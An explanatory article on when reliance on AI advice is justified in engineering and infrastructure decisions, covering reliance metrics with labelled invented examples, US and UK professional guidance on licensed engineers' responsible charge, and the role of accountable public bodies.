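# Trust in AI advice for engineering and infrastructure decisions, and when reliance is justified

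## AI advice, trust and reliance in engineering decisions

AI advice is a prediction, rating, design or recommendation that an AI system produces and that a person or organisation may follow or reject. In engineering and infrastructure, it covers questions such as which water pipes to dig up, how badly a bridge has deteriorated, what a project will cost and how to relieve a congested power line. A utility manager, an engineer or a public board still makes the decision. Automated systems that run equipment without a human decision raise different problems and are outside the subject.

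Use of AI advice is growing but uneven. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, a 2026 preprint by Samsami, a civil engineer at the University of New Haven, cites a US industry survey in which 61 percent of construction firms reported using AI software or investing more in it, up from 44 percent a year earlier. Twenty-three percent applied it to cost estimating. The preprint also cites a worldwide survey of more than 2,200 built-environment professionals, in which 45 percent reported no use of AI.

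People who agree that AI advice can be useful still disagree about how far to rely on it. Some think a licensed engineer must make the decision, while others think accountable public bodies must. Others would follow the advice wherever it is better than the alternative, and some think no amount of testing can justify relying on it where failure is rare and catastrophic. Much depends on the kind of advice and on what "trust" and "reliance" mean.

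### Four kinds of advice

A classification puts a case into a category. For example, a city may need to classify service lines, the pipes that connect houses to the water main, by whether they contain lead. Records are often poor, and finding out for certain usually means digging. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model for this task in Flint, Michigan. Such a model uses houses where crews have already seen the pipe to learn how its material relates to facts the city holds about every house, such as age and location. It then estimates the probability of lead at each unchecked house, and a cut-off turns that probability into "lead" or "not lead". Errors can lead crews to dig up copper pipes unnecessarily or leave lead ones in the ground. The model is most likely to err where the unchecked houses differ from the checked ones, for instance because crews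 dug first in the oldest streets. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it is now used for.

A condition rating places an asset on an ordered scale. US inspectors rate a bridge deck, the part that carries the traffic, from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). To automate the rating, developers train an image-recognition network on photographs of decks to match the ratings inspectors gave them. The network therefore reproduces the inspectors' judgement, including its inconsistencies. If two inspectors would give the same deck a 5 and a 6, there is no more reliable rating to train on. Photographs also miss damage below the surface, such as corroding steel or concrete that has begun to separate in layers. An error of one grade may go unnoticed for years, and it matters most when it puts the deck on the wrong side of the grade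 at which the owner pays for repairs.

A forecast can't be checked against the outcome when it is made. To predict a tunnel's cost, an analyst fits a model relating the final cost of finished tunnels to their length, diameter, ground conditions and date, then enters the values for the planned tunnel. The prediction is uncertain because few past tunnels resemble any given new one, boreholes sample only a little of the ground, and prices change during the years of construction. A single figure without a range hides this uncertainty. Checking the forecast afterwards is also difficult because the owner may have changed the design, in which case the estimate and the final bill are for different tunnels.

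These three kinds of advice all come from what Samsami describes as the older construction tools, prediction models that give a user one result to consider. Since 2025, vendors have been selling contractors newer products built from large language models. A large language model is a statistical function fitted to a very large body of text. It generates an answer by adding a probable continuation to the text it receives. An engineer can ask one which clause of a building code governs a beam, or ask for a plan to relieve a congested power line, and receive a page of fluent reasoning or a complete design.

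AI models characteristically fail by stating falsehoods confidently. Samsami explains that a model can make a statement about a code provision without having consulted any provision, and that the statement looks no different from a correct one. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds the governing text and supplies it to the model with the question. Retrieval reduces false answers but does not eliminate them. Samsami cites tests on legal questions, in which Dahl and colleagues (2024) found false answers to between 58 and 88 percent of questions about US court cases, and Magesh and colleagues (2025) found them on 17 to 33 percent of queries to commercial tools with retrieval. Those tests used older models, and court cases are not building codes, so the percentages don't show how often a current engineering product fails. Buyers have little else to go on, because suppliers in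 the construction sector, according to Samsami, publish no failure rates.

Open-ended answers are also harder to grade. Whether a pipe contains lead has one correct answer, but two different plans for a power line may both be sound, and a third may be sound except for one load.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts an adviser expects it to perform well and stands to lose something if it does not. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice, whether or not the person trusts it. Trustworthiness is how well the adviser actually performs the task. Ideally, trust is based on trustworthiness, a view that *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reports is widely held among researchers. But users can judge trustworthiness only from an interface, a sales presentation or a few remembered cases, and may overestimate or underestimate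 it.

People's attitude towards an adviser also does not always match their behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Conversely, someone may trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

People may rely on an AI tool they don't trust when they are required to use it. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 graphic designers at a Japanese online advertising company, where a model scores each draft for its likely effectiveness. Company rules require a new design to outscore the best-performing advertisement already running in the same campaign. One designer lost all trust in the model after an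 image of the exploding Earth scored well in a campaign aimed at women, but kept working to the score. When the sales team asked why a design used a certain image, the designer could answer that it had won. The sample is small and includes no engineers, and most of the researchers work for the company that developed the tool. Still, it is easy to imagine the same situation in an engineering office where management has made a tool compulsory.

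People may rely on AI they doubt even when nobody compels them to. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought AI systems were less accurate than human experts but still used them heavily, because they could do so at two in the morning and without fear of being judged. Similarly, a water utility with bad records and too little money to dig everywhere may doubt a model but use it because guessing is worse.

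A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in that behaviour. Conversely, *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that researchers who measure only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people who follow a system trust it.

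### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Whatever the attitude behind it, a decision to follow or reject advice falls into one of four cases.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough independent checking.

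The table has a weakness, which is that it ignores what the person would have done unaided. An engineer who already believed a pipe was lead, and then received the advice "lead", has not obviously relied on anything. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) accordingly excludes such cases: where the first judgement and the advice coincide, an observer cannot tell reliance from agreement. Schemmer and colleagues do the same. In their procedure the person answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again, and two rates summarise what happened when the first answer and the advice differed:

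- The rate of switching to correct advice (their "relative AI reliance") is the number of cases in which a person who began wrong adopted correct advice, divided by all cases in which the person began wrong and the advice was correct.
- The rate of keeping a correct answer (their "relative self-reliance") is the number of cases in which a person who began right held out against wrong advice, divided by all cases in which the person began right and the advice was wrong.

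Suppose an engineer judges 100 service lines, with invented numbers. Alone she is right about 70 of them; the model is right about 80.

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **77** | **23** |

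She switches to correct advice in 10 of the 25 cases where her first answer was wrong, or 40 percent, and keeps a correct answer against wrong advice in 12 of 15, or 80 percent. The simple four-case count makes her use of good advice look better. On that count she followed right advice 65 times out of 80, or 81 percent, but in 55 of the 65 she had already reached the answer herself. In the bottom row, the engineer and the model agree on five wrong answers, and nothing in the procedure prompts her to check them again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreement with an AI system's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning.

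Her final score of 77 is higher than the 70 she scored alone but lower than the model's 80. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance over a series of decisions appropriate only if the person does better with advice than both the person alone and the model alone, so her reliance doesn't meet their standard.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Those who saw the AI's advice without explanations switched to correct advice 29.59 percent of the time and kept a correct answer 71.87 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 55.50 to 53.94 percent. The model's accuracy was 86 percent, but the researchers picked reviews so that its advice was right only half the time, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. Caution therefore made more sense than it would in ordinary use of the model. The participants were also not much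 like engineers, a limitation common to the field. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used novices. They add that the measures assume a fixed right answer, which the output of a language model often lacks.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the definition because it grades a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. The engineer and the model disagreed on 40 pipes, and the model was right about 25 of them. If nothing in the records lets her tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, her best policy is to accept its answer on all 40, which would raise her score from 77 to 80. The four-case table would then count 15 cases of over-reliance, even though she had followed the best policy available to her.

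Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. For the engineer this is 13 in 40, or 32.5 percent. They compare it with the level that a rational person with the same information would choose, and split any shortfall into the loss from deferring too often or too rarely and the loss from deferring on the wrong cases. Someone who defers too rarely may only need to learn how accurate the model is, while someone who defers on the wrong cases needs better information about each case. Guo and colleagues also measure both losses by how serious the mistakes are, so an error counts less when the two options are nearly equal than when one is clearly better.

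Their objection is a good reason to distinguish appropriate reliance from justified reliance. Reliance is justified when the evidence available at the time of the decision supports it, given the consequences of a mistake. A crew that digs where a well-tested model gives a 90 percent chance of finding lead pipe is justified in relying on the model, even if the pipe turns out to be copper. An engineer who takes a beam size from an untested chatbot has no such justification, even if the size happens to be right. Because appropriate reliance is counted after the outcome is known, only justification can guide a person who has to decide today.

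### What kind of decision it is

The amount of evidence needed to justify relying on advice depends on the decision as well as the adviser. Four features of the decision matter most: how often it recurs, how soon the decision-maker learns the outcome, whether a mistake can be undone, and how serious a failure would be.

| | Digging up a suspect pipe | Closing a worn bridge | Making a 50-year investment |
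|---|---|---|---|
| **Recurrence** | Thousands of times in one city | Rare for any one bridge | Once in that form |
| **Time to outcome** | The same day, where crews dig | Sometimes never | Decades |
| **Reversibility** | High for a needless dig; drinking lead has lasting effects | A closed bridge can reopen; a collapse is final | Low once built |
| **Cost of failure** | A wasted dig, or lead in one home's water | Detours and lost trade, or deaths | Capital sunk in the wrong asset, or years of shortage |

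When similar decisions recur and their outcomes are known quickly, a system builds up a track record, the recorded outcomes of its past advice in real use. Predictions about pipe materials suit this well, because crews can dig up a pipe and compare it with the prediction. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (2026) examines this comparison for New York State. However, the record covers only the pipes that crews expose. If they dig only where the model predicts lead, they find its false alarms but almost none of the lead pipes it missed.

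If an owner closes a bridge on an AI's advice, nobody learns whether it would have stood had it stayed open. If the advice is to keep it open and the bridge survives the year, that is weak evidence that the advice was sound, because most bridges in poor condition survive a year. For a 50-year investment, such as a reservoir sized to a demand forecast, the people who relied on the forecast will have retired before anyone can tell whether it was right. The owner can sometimes build in stages instead, deciding on each stage once demand is clearer.

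The probability at which a city should dig up a pipe that may be lead depends on the losses from digging needlessly and from leaving lead in place. Let p be the probability that the pipe is lead, D the cost of digging up a pipe that proves to be copper, and L the net loss from leaving a lead pipe in place. On average, digging is the better choice when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × D, or equivalently when p exceeds D / (D + L). If L is nine times D, the threshold is 10 percent, and the city should dig at many houses where the pipe is probably copper. A tool that displays only "lead" or "not lead" has a threshold built in, perhaps one that nobody at the utility chose. The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten pipes given a 10 percent probability turns out to be lead.

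### Where advice becomes action

AI output is advice as long as someone can reject it before it takes effect. For Samsami, whether software is advisory depends on what it may write. An agent here is a language model with a task, a set of documents and systems it may consult, and a set of actions it may take. It advises when it drafts a deck rating for an inspector to accept or refuse. Samsami no longer counts the arrangement as advisory if the agent may enter the rating directly in the asset register, the owner's database of its assets and their condition.

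The register matters because other people and programs read from it. In Samsami's hypothetical example, a contractor buys one platform with five agents for a bridge rehabilitation programme, and at two points one agent's output becomes another's input. A wrong deck rating could therefore enter a cost forecast as settled fact. Even if each agent has a competent owner, there may be nobody in a position to see the error pass between agents.

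An AI system's output can determine what happens even if the system has no write access. The advertising designers whom Ogawa and colleagues interviewed kept control of every image, but under the company's rules a low score in effect sent a draft back for more work. Similarly, when a utility automatically issues work orders for every address above a cut-off, whoever set the cut-off makes the decision.

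## The case for leaving decisions with a licensed engineer

Professional engineering bodies generally hold that a licensed engineer should make the decision, whatever advice an AI system gives. In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers based on education, experience and examinations. A licensed engineer signs plans and stamps them with a seal bearing the engineer's name and licence number, which shows who takes responsibility for the plans.

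The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) takes this position in *Policy Statement 573* (2024). ASCE accepts that AI could make civil engineering more efficient, but believes the engineer must keep responsibility for planning, design, construction, operation and maintenance. Its reasons are that nobody can hold an AI system accountable and that AI cannot replace a professional engineer's training, experience and judgement. Because the list includes planning and maintenance, the policy covers choices such as which pipes to replace as well as structural calculations. The statement is only a few paragraphs long and cites no evidence for either reason.

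The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the US licensing boards, added in 2025 that engineers should check AI outputs independently before using them and document the methods, data and assumptions behind them. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent this text to its engineers as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), with a letter explaining that it was not law or rule in the state. Canadian regulators take a similar position. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, reminds engineers in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that their existing duties still apply when they use AI.

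These bodies all hold that an engineer may take advice from an AI model, but must make the decision and must have been involved closely enough in the work to make it.

### Responsible charge

The requirement to be close to the work comes from a US licensing doctrine called responsible charge. The NCEES model law, a template for state statutes, defines it as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. Under *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, the engineer takes an active part from conception to completion, and either makes the engineering decisions personally or supervises and controls the people who make them. Reviewing drawings someone else has prepared, without having taken part in the design, does not count.

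A finished drawing shows what the designer chose but little of what the designer assumed or left out. Suppose a drawing gives the size of a floor beam in a plant room. A reviewer can confirm that the beam carries every load in the calculation, but the arithmetic will be correct even if nobody listed the replacement boiler that workers will one day drag across the floor. An engineer who took part from the start and talked to the people who run the building is more likely to know about the boiler.

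The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applies the state's version of the doctrine to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The engineer must have the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress and must be able to answer questions about the decisions in it.

The doctrine is hard to apply to AI tools because they can return a complete design at once, leaving no work in progress to supervise. An engineer can still take part by setting the design criteria beforehand and asking for one step at a time. But someone who types a short request and checks the result is doing roughly what NSPE considers insufficient.

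States do permit some review after the fact. An engineer in North Carolina may take responsibility for adapting a standard design to a new site after reviewing the plans, according to *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance*, a summary from the American Council of Engineering Companies. Utah's rule, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, lets an engineer seal work that another licensed engineer or architect partly prepared, after a thorough review. Under the Utah rule, a licensed person was also responsible for the original work, which is not true of a design from a language model.

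### NSPE's rulings, from computer drafting to AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, a panel of engineers, gives opinions on real or hypothetical cases to guide the profession. It addressed AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

An experienced environmental engineer was preparing a report for a client on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of data from a site the engineer had observed for over a year. The client also needed plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer was a less confident writer, and the mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired, so the engineer used AI software for both jobs, including a newly released drafting tool the engineer had never tried.

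The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for existing text that matched its wording. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review, making a few adjustments for site conditions, and did not mention the AI in either document. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but was otherwise satisfied with it. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features required by local regulations.

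The board made three rulings:

- **The report:** Using AI was partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked the text properly, so it remained under the engineer's direction and control. But the engineer had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out technical citations.
- **The plans:** Using the drafting tool was not unethical in itself. Sealing its output without maintaining responsible charge was. The board compared the tool to an intern, to whom an engineer should give guidelines and constraints, and whose proposals the engineer should challenge and understand before accepting them.
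- **Disclosure:** The engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

The board's ruling on disclosure is weaker than its reasoning. In its discussion, the board says AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure, under the rule that engineers give credit for others' work. But in its conclusion, it only recommends that engineers consider disclosing AI use when it plays a significant role. An engineer could cite the opinion to support either disclosing AI use or not disclosing it.

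The ruling on the report is also lenient under a literal definition of responsible charge, since software wrote the draft and the engineer reviewed it afterwards. The ruling seems to have been based on the engineer's knowledge of the subject and close review of the draft.

The board had already considered a milder form of the question in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, which concerned computer-aided drafting and design. It worried that engineers would use the software as a "crutch" and might adopt solutions they did not fully understand because it had worked well for them before. It still allowed an engineer to seal plans produced with the software, including plans others prepared under the engineer's direction, provided the engineer reviewed them "in some detail".

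To reach that conclusion, the board had to soften an earlier ruling. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm had sealed his staff's plans without reviewing them in detail, because there were too many and he trusted the people he had hired. The board found this unethical, and many engineers protested that the ruling conflicted with ordinary practice. In Case 90-6, the board agreed that its code should reflect prevailing practice and not set an impossible standard. It would now allow an engineer to seal his staff's plans if he had checked them in some detail. The same reasoning could loosen the rules on AI. If most firms come to seal AI-generated plans after a quick look, the board will face pressure to accept that as reasonable.

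The board was stricter in NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998), Case 98-3. A chemical engineer with no experience of designing facilities bought a CD-ROM advertised as reducing any construction project to pointing and clicking, and began to offer design services. The board ruled this unethical because a disc could not give the engineer the missing competence, and compared the purchase to a certificate from a diploma mill. It did not examine any design produced with the CD-ROM, and its reasoning did not require it to, because even a good design would not have made the engineer competent to judge it. In Case 24-2, by contrast, the board considered the engineer competent but not diligent enough.

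### What the guidance asks engineers to do

Licensing boards and engineering institutions agree that the engineer remains responsible for AI-assisted work, but they disagree about what the engineer must do to meet that responsibility. North Carolina's guidelines are detailed, while the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software and concludes that existing rules are adequate. In Britain, the Institution of Structural Engineers covers language models in *Calculation models* and company policy in *Implementing AI in structural engineering*. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues, gives the advice of a working group that Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, set up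 in 2025.

| | Records | Checking | Telling the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors** | Detailed records of inputs, outputs, methods and validation | The engineer must be able to reproduce the output without AI | No stated duty |
| **Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors** | No new duty | Review for completeness, accuracy and agreement with accepted principles | No stated duty |
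| **Institution of Structural Engineers** | Name the language model used, where the design needs an independent check | A competent, professionally qualified human checks the work | Always |
| **Cortis and colleagues** | Document AI use and link outputs to their sources | Depends on risk, from a basic review to formal verification and independent review | No specific duty, though AI use should be transparent |

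North Carolina's test of whether an engineer can reproduce the output works well for a beam calculation, because an engineer who can't redo the calculation without the software probably can't tell when it is wrong. The test works badly for a model fitted to thousands of pipe records, because no engineer could reproduce its probabilities by hand. Engineers have to check those by digging up pipes. If choosing which pipes to dig up counts as an engineering service, a strict reading of the guidelines would exclude some of the advice that is easiest to test against outcomes.

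Of the four, only the Institution of Structural Engineers addresses what happens when the checker also uses AI. For designs that need an independent check under the UK's manual for roads and bridges, it advises the checker not to use the same language model as the designer, or any tool built on that model. Many products with different names run on the same few commercial models, so a designer and a checker could unknowingly use the same one and miss the same errors.

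The Institution also advises engineers not to let language models perform any calculations, but its support for this is thin. It asked ChatGPT, which was then running on GPT-4, how reliable language models were at calculation, and verified and edited the answer in June 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this advice is more out of date than the advice on independence.

Cortis and colleagues are the most explicit about matching the amount of checking to the stakes. A tidied-up paragraph needs a basic read, whereas anything that influences a safety-critical element needs formal verification and a second reviewer. A small firm could realistically follow this, but it depends on someone placing each task in the right tier. A summary of inspection records may look like low-risk paperwork even if an owner later uses it to decide whether to keep a bridge open.

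Much of the guidance is advisory. The American Council of Engineering Companies says its *Guidelines on the Use of AI by Design Professional Firms* are neither requirements nor part of the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a professional. Surveyors have moved faster, with the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors setting a professional standard that applies to all its members from 9 March 2026, according to Sensors and Systems' *RICS releases first global standard for responsible use of AI in surveying* (2025).

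The guidance rests on three separate arguments, and they do not all support the same rule. The arguments are that somebody must be answerable, that engineers know things that are missing from the data, and that skills decline without practice.

### Somebody must be answerable

ASCE is right that nobody can hold software accountable, since it has no licence to lose. An engineer has a licence, which a licensing board can revoke or restrict. When someone in Alabama complains about an engineer's competence, technical advisers examine the engineer's documents and help the board's investigators decide whether there is probable cause of a violation. The board picks an adviser from a different part of the state where possible, according to Alabama BELS's *2026 April BELS Newsletter* (2026). North Carolina's board can restrict an engineer's area of practice or order re-examination, according to NCDOT's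 *Ethics Program 2026* (2026). Knowing this gives engineers a reason to take care.

Looking for the person answerable for a decision can also reveal that no one is. The State of Minnesota describes a structure with precast concrete parts whose precast engineer had accepted responsibility only for those parts. A review found that no licensed engineer was in responsible charge of the whole structure, and the parties quickly corrected this. Samsami's hypothetical bridge programme, in which one AI agent passes a wrong rating to another, has the same kind of gap.

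However, the argument establishes only that somebody must answer for the decision, which is less than the profession wants from it. That person need not second-guess every piece of advice. An engineer could answer for choosing a pipe model, testing it on local streets and setting the cut-off, and then follow its advice at 5,000 addresses. The board would still know whom to question if the model proved poor.

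Engineers are also less answerable for a decision like the size of a reservoir, since they may retire before anyone learns the outcome. Many other engineers are outside the licensing system. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* objects to state laws that exempt certain organisations and individuals from licensing even where their work directly affects public safety. These laws would have to change before a licensed engineer could be required to make the decisions in exempt work.

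### Engineers know things the data leave out

Some of what engineers know is not recorded. A crew may have replaced half a street's pipes without updating the records, or a bridge deck may sound hollow near one joint. Engineers also have tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully put into words, such as a feeling that a soil report looks too good for the valley it covers. The Institution of Structural Engineers rejects language models as independent checkers on these grounds, saying that they lack the experience, judgement and grasp of context to recognise subtle but serious errors.

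Case 24-2 supports the argument poorly. The missing safety features were in written local regulations, which a tool with retrieval might have found, and the engineer missed the omission despite having observed the site for more than a year. The Institution also advises engineers using language models to state the location, the type of structure and the materials, and for a historic building its age and the reason for the alteration. Following this advice further narrows the gap between engineer and model by supplying facts the model would otherwise lack.

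The case for leaving a decision with a licensed engineer is stronger for some decisions than for others. An inspector who has walked the same bridge for ten years may well know something that photographs do not show, whereas an engineer at a desk with a list of 5,000 addresses is mostly looking at the same records the model was given.

A utility can measure the difference by recording every case in which an engineer overrides the model, then digging to see who was right. In the invented example of 100 service lines, the engineer disagreed with the model 40 times and was right in 15 of those cases, or 37.5 percent. She rejected its advice in 27 of the 40 and was right in 12 of those 27, or 44 percent. She was therefore somewhat better than chance at picking out the model's mistakes, so she had some information the model lacked. It was too little to make overriding the model worthwhile, at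 least if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Another engineer, or the same one on streets she knew well, might do much better. The strength of the argument from tacit knowledge depends on the engineer and the decision, and a utility can test it when decisions recur and their outcomes are known quickly.

### Competence decays without exercise

Engineers acquire judgement partly by doing routine work, some of which AI tools are taking over. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns that firms may be deskilling their younger engineers by using AI for tasks they once gave to graduates. Its remedy is to keep the tools from the most junior staff until they have shown that they understand the process themselves. *An ethical framework for AI in structural engineering* (Wala, 2025) also lists the erosion of judgement, intuition and technical skills among the core ethical risks.

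The Institution tells engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior whose work a senior must check. Today's seniors learned by doing junior work, so if software does that work, a firm needs another way to train people who can check it.

Evidence on this is scarce. The Institution presents deskilling as a risk but gives no measurements. Cortis and colleagues describe a 2024 class at Dublin City University in which students discussed good and bad uses of ChatGPT. Non-experts at first found it hard to judge the quality of AI-generated text, but could analyse it better after reading it in detail and discussing it. This fits the view that checking takes expertise. However, the students weren't engineers, the account is a teaching report rather than an experiment, and it gives no evidence on whether experts lose skill.

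Engineers have also given up skills without obvious harm. Few now draw plans by hand, and NSPE's ethics board regarded the earliest computer-aided design as merely a drafting enhancement. The skills worth protecting are those an engineer needs to notice that an answer is wrong. A firm can preserve them with regular practice, for example by having engineers size some beams unaided before they see the software's answer, so protecting these skills doesn't require engineers to make every decision themselves.

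If the worry that engineers lose skill without practice is justified, it also counts against the compromise that most of the guidance recommends, in which AI drafts and an engineer reviews. An engineer who only reviews still has the authority to decide, but no longer gets the practice that justified it. North Carolina's guidelines offer some protection because they require engineers to be able to reproduce the AI's output, which means staying in practice. However, they don't require engineers to reproduce it on every job.

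### Does naming the decision-maker improve the decision?

Critics can accept all of this and still object that a rule about who decides does not show that the decision will be better. The engineer in Case 24-2 was licensed and experienced, but the client found the errors.

Even without AI, a license does not guarantee good work. *Florida Board Drafting Rules That Could Stem Bogus Engineering Reports in Claims* (Rabb, 2026) reports several years of complaints about reports and testimony by some Florida engineers in insurance disputes. *Questionable Engineering Reports Continue to Be a Problem in Claims Litigation* (Miles, 2026) reports that the state's board considered new rules on engineers' ethical responsibilities in May 2026 but did not adopt them. Complaints from the losing side of an insurance dispute do not prove that a report was bad, and they are weak evidence of how common bad reports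 are.

A seal can also be on a document that no engineer has properly examined. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers warns against stamping drawings without meaningful oversight when a firm outsources its technical work. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects says it removed licence numbers from its public website because of a rise in fraudulent seals, particularly through online freelance marketplaces (*Individual License Numbers Removed from Licensee Lookup*).

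The profession replies that responsible charge means much more than a name on a drawing. In advice to the US standards agency NIST, NSPE asked for a licensed engineer or other certified person to oversee AI projects, with authority to approve or reject the process. NSPE also holds that anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure, and it calls for rigorous testing and continuous monitoring. When the federal budget office proposed relying on voluntary standards for AI, NSPE recommended third-party verification with a professional engineer in responsible charge. NSPE has an obvious interest in rules that create work for its members, although that doesn't make its proposals wrong.

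The reply explains how an engineer with real control could improve a decision. To show that engineers do, a study would have to compare the engineer alone, the model alone and the engineer with the model's advice on the same cases. The guidance from ASCE, the two state boards, the Institution of Structural Engineers and Engineers Europe reports no such comparison, and experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers catch wrong advice. For a one-off design from a tool with no track record, an owner can't run the comparison in time, and an engineer's training and past work are the better evidence available. A utility that digs up thousands of pipes can run the comparison within a season, and then has little reason to settle the matter by rule.

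## The case for leaving public choices with accountable public bodies

Some people think that choices about public infrastructure belong with bodies that answer to the public, such as city councils, elected water boards and ministries. They may accept that an AI model forecasts better than anyone on the council, but they argue that infrastructure decisions settle who is protected, who pays and who waits, and that these questions can't be answered by accuracy alone. For example, a utility can learn from a season of digging whether its engineer or its model is better at finding lead, but not whether crews should start on the streets with the most lead pipes or on those with the most small children.

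### Two flood schemes

In an invented example, a town can afford only one of two flood schemes, which cost the same. Each would cut the yearly chance of a flood in its own area from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. A flood does damage equal to a fifth of the value of each flooded home.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| **Homes protected** | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| **Value of each home** | 400,000 | 200,000 |
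| **Total value protected** | 400 million | 360 million |
| **Average damage avoided per year** | 1.2 million | 1.08 million |
| **Average number of homes spared a flood per year** | 15 | 27 |

Scheme A protects more property value, while scheme B protects more households. Both results come from the same forecast, and even a perfect forecast would not settle the disagreement over which scheme to choose. Someone who prefers A can argue that the town should prevent as much damage as it can for its money. Someone who prefers B can argue that a flooded family loses its home for months whatever the home is worth, and that poorer families have less to fall back on.

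Better forecasts can sometimes make the disagreement irrelevant. If new modelling showed that A reduced the risk by less than 0.9 times as much as B, B would be better by both measures. If A reduced it by more than 1.8 times as much, A would be better by both. Between those ratios, the answer depends on what the town decides to count.

A model that ranks schemes by avoided damage has that decision built in, and a council that sees only the ranking may not notice. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on the governance of public space, describes this as a general feature of algorithms in city government, which turn contested public goals into measurement conventions.

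Setting the threshold for digging up a suspect pipe involves a similar hidden choice, because it depends on how bad it is to leave lead in place. A toxicologist can estimate how much lead a child would drink, but that estimate doesn't settle how much a town should spend to prevent it. If the council gives that harm twice the weight, a 10 percent threshold falls to about 5 percent, and crews dig at more houses even though the model hasn't changed.

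### What accountability adds

A licensing board can discipline an engineer for incompetence, but it has no standards for deciding whether expensive homes should take priority over a larger number of cheaper ones. Engineering training doesn't give engineers special authority on that question either.

People who want public bodies to decide usually appeal to legitimacy, which makes a decision deserve support even from those who lose by it. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, use three commonly used categories of legitimacy: input (whether citizens have a say), throughput (whether the process is fair and open) and output (whether the results are good). A more accurate model directly improves only the output.

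On this view, a decision is legitimate only if it comes with reasons people can contest. If the council chooses scheme A because it protects more property value, residents of the other area can object that house prices are the wrong measure. If the council says only that the model ranked A first, they have nothing to argue with. Residents must also be able to appeal to a court or another independent body that can make the council reconsider. Voters must be able to remove the officials responsible for a flood scheme, and they have no such power over a software supplier, which risks at most losing a contract.

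The engineering profession accepts part of this. In *Policy Statement 139* (2025), ASCE supports community involvement in the design of infrastructure projects and in the laws and regulations that govern them. It encourages engineers to disclose and discuss the environmental, social and economic effects of decisions with affected communities, and expects this openness to help public officials make better-informed decisions. The society has had a version of the policy since before 1974. The current text does not mention AI or cite evidence for its claim that public involvement improves projects.

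The society's policy on AI requires the engineer to keep responsibility for planning. The statement is compatible with that policy if the engineer answers for the analysis and the officials answer for the choice. However, the statement calls only for "appropriate" involvement, so a utility could hold a public meeting about a ranking it has no intention of changing and still claim to have followed the statement.

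A human official's signature may not be enough to give a decision real reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in unemployment benefit cases to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool would analyse the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a decision, which a human referee would sign if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would have to revise the document, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy.

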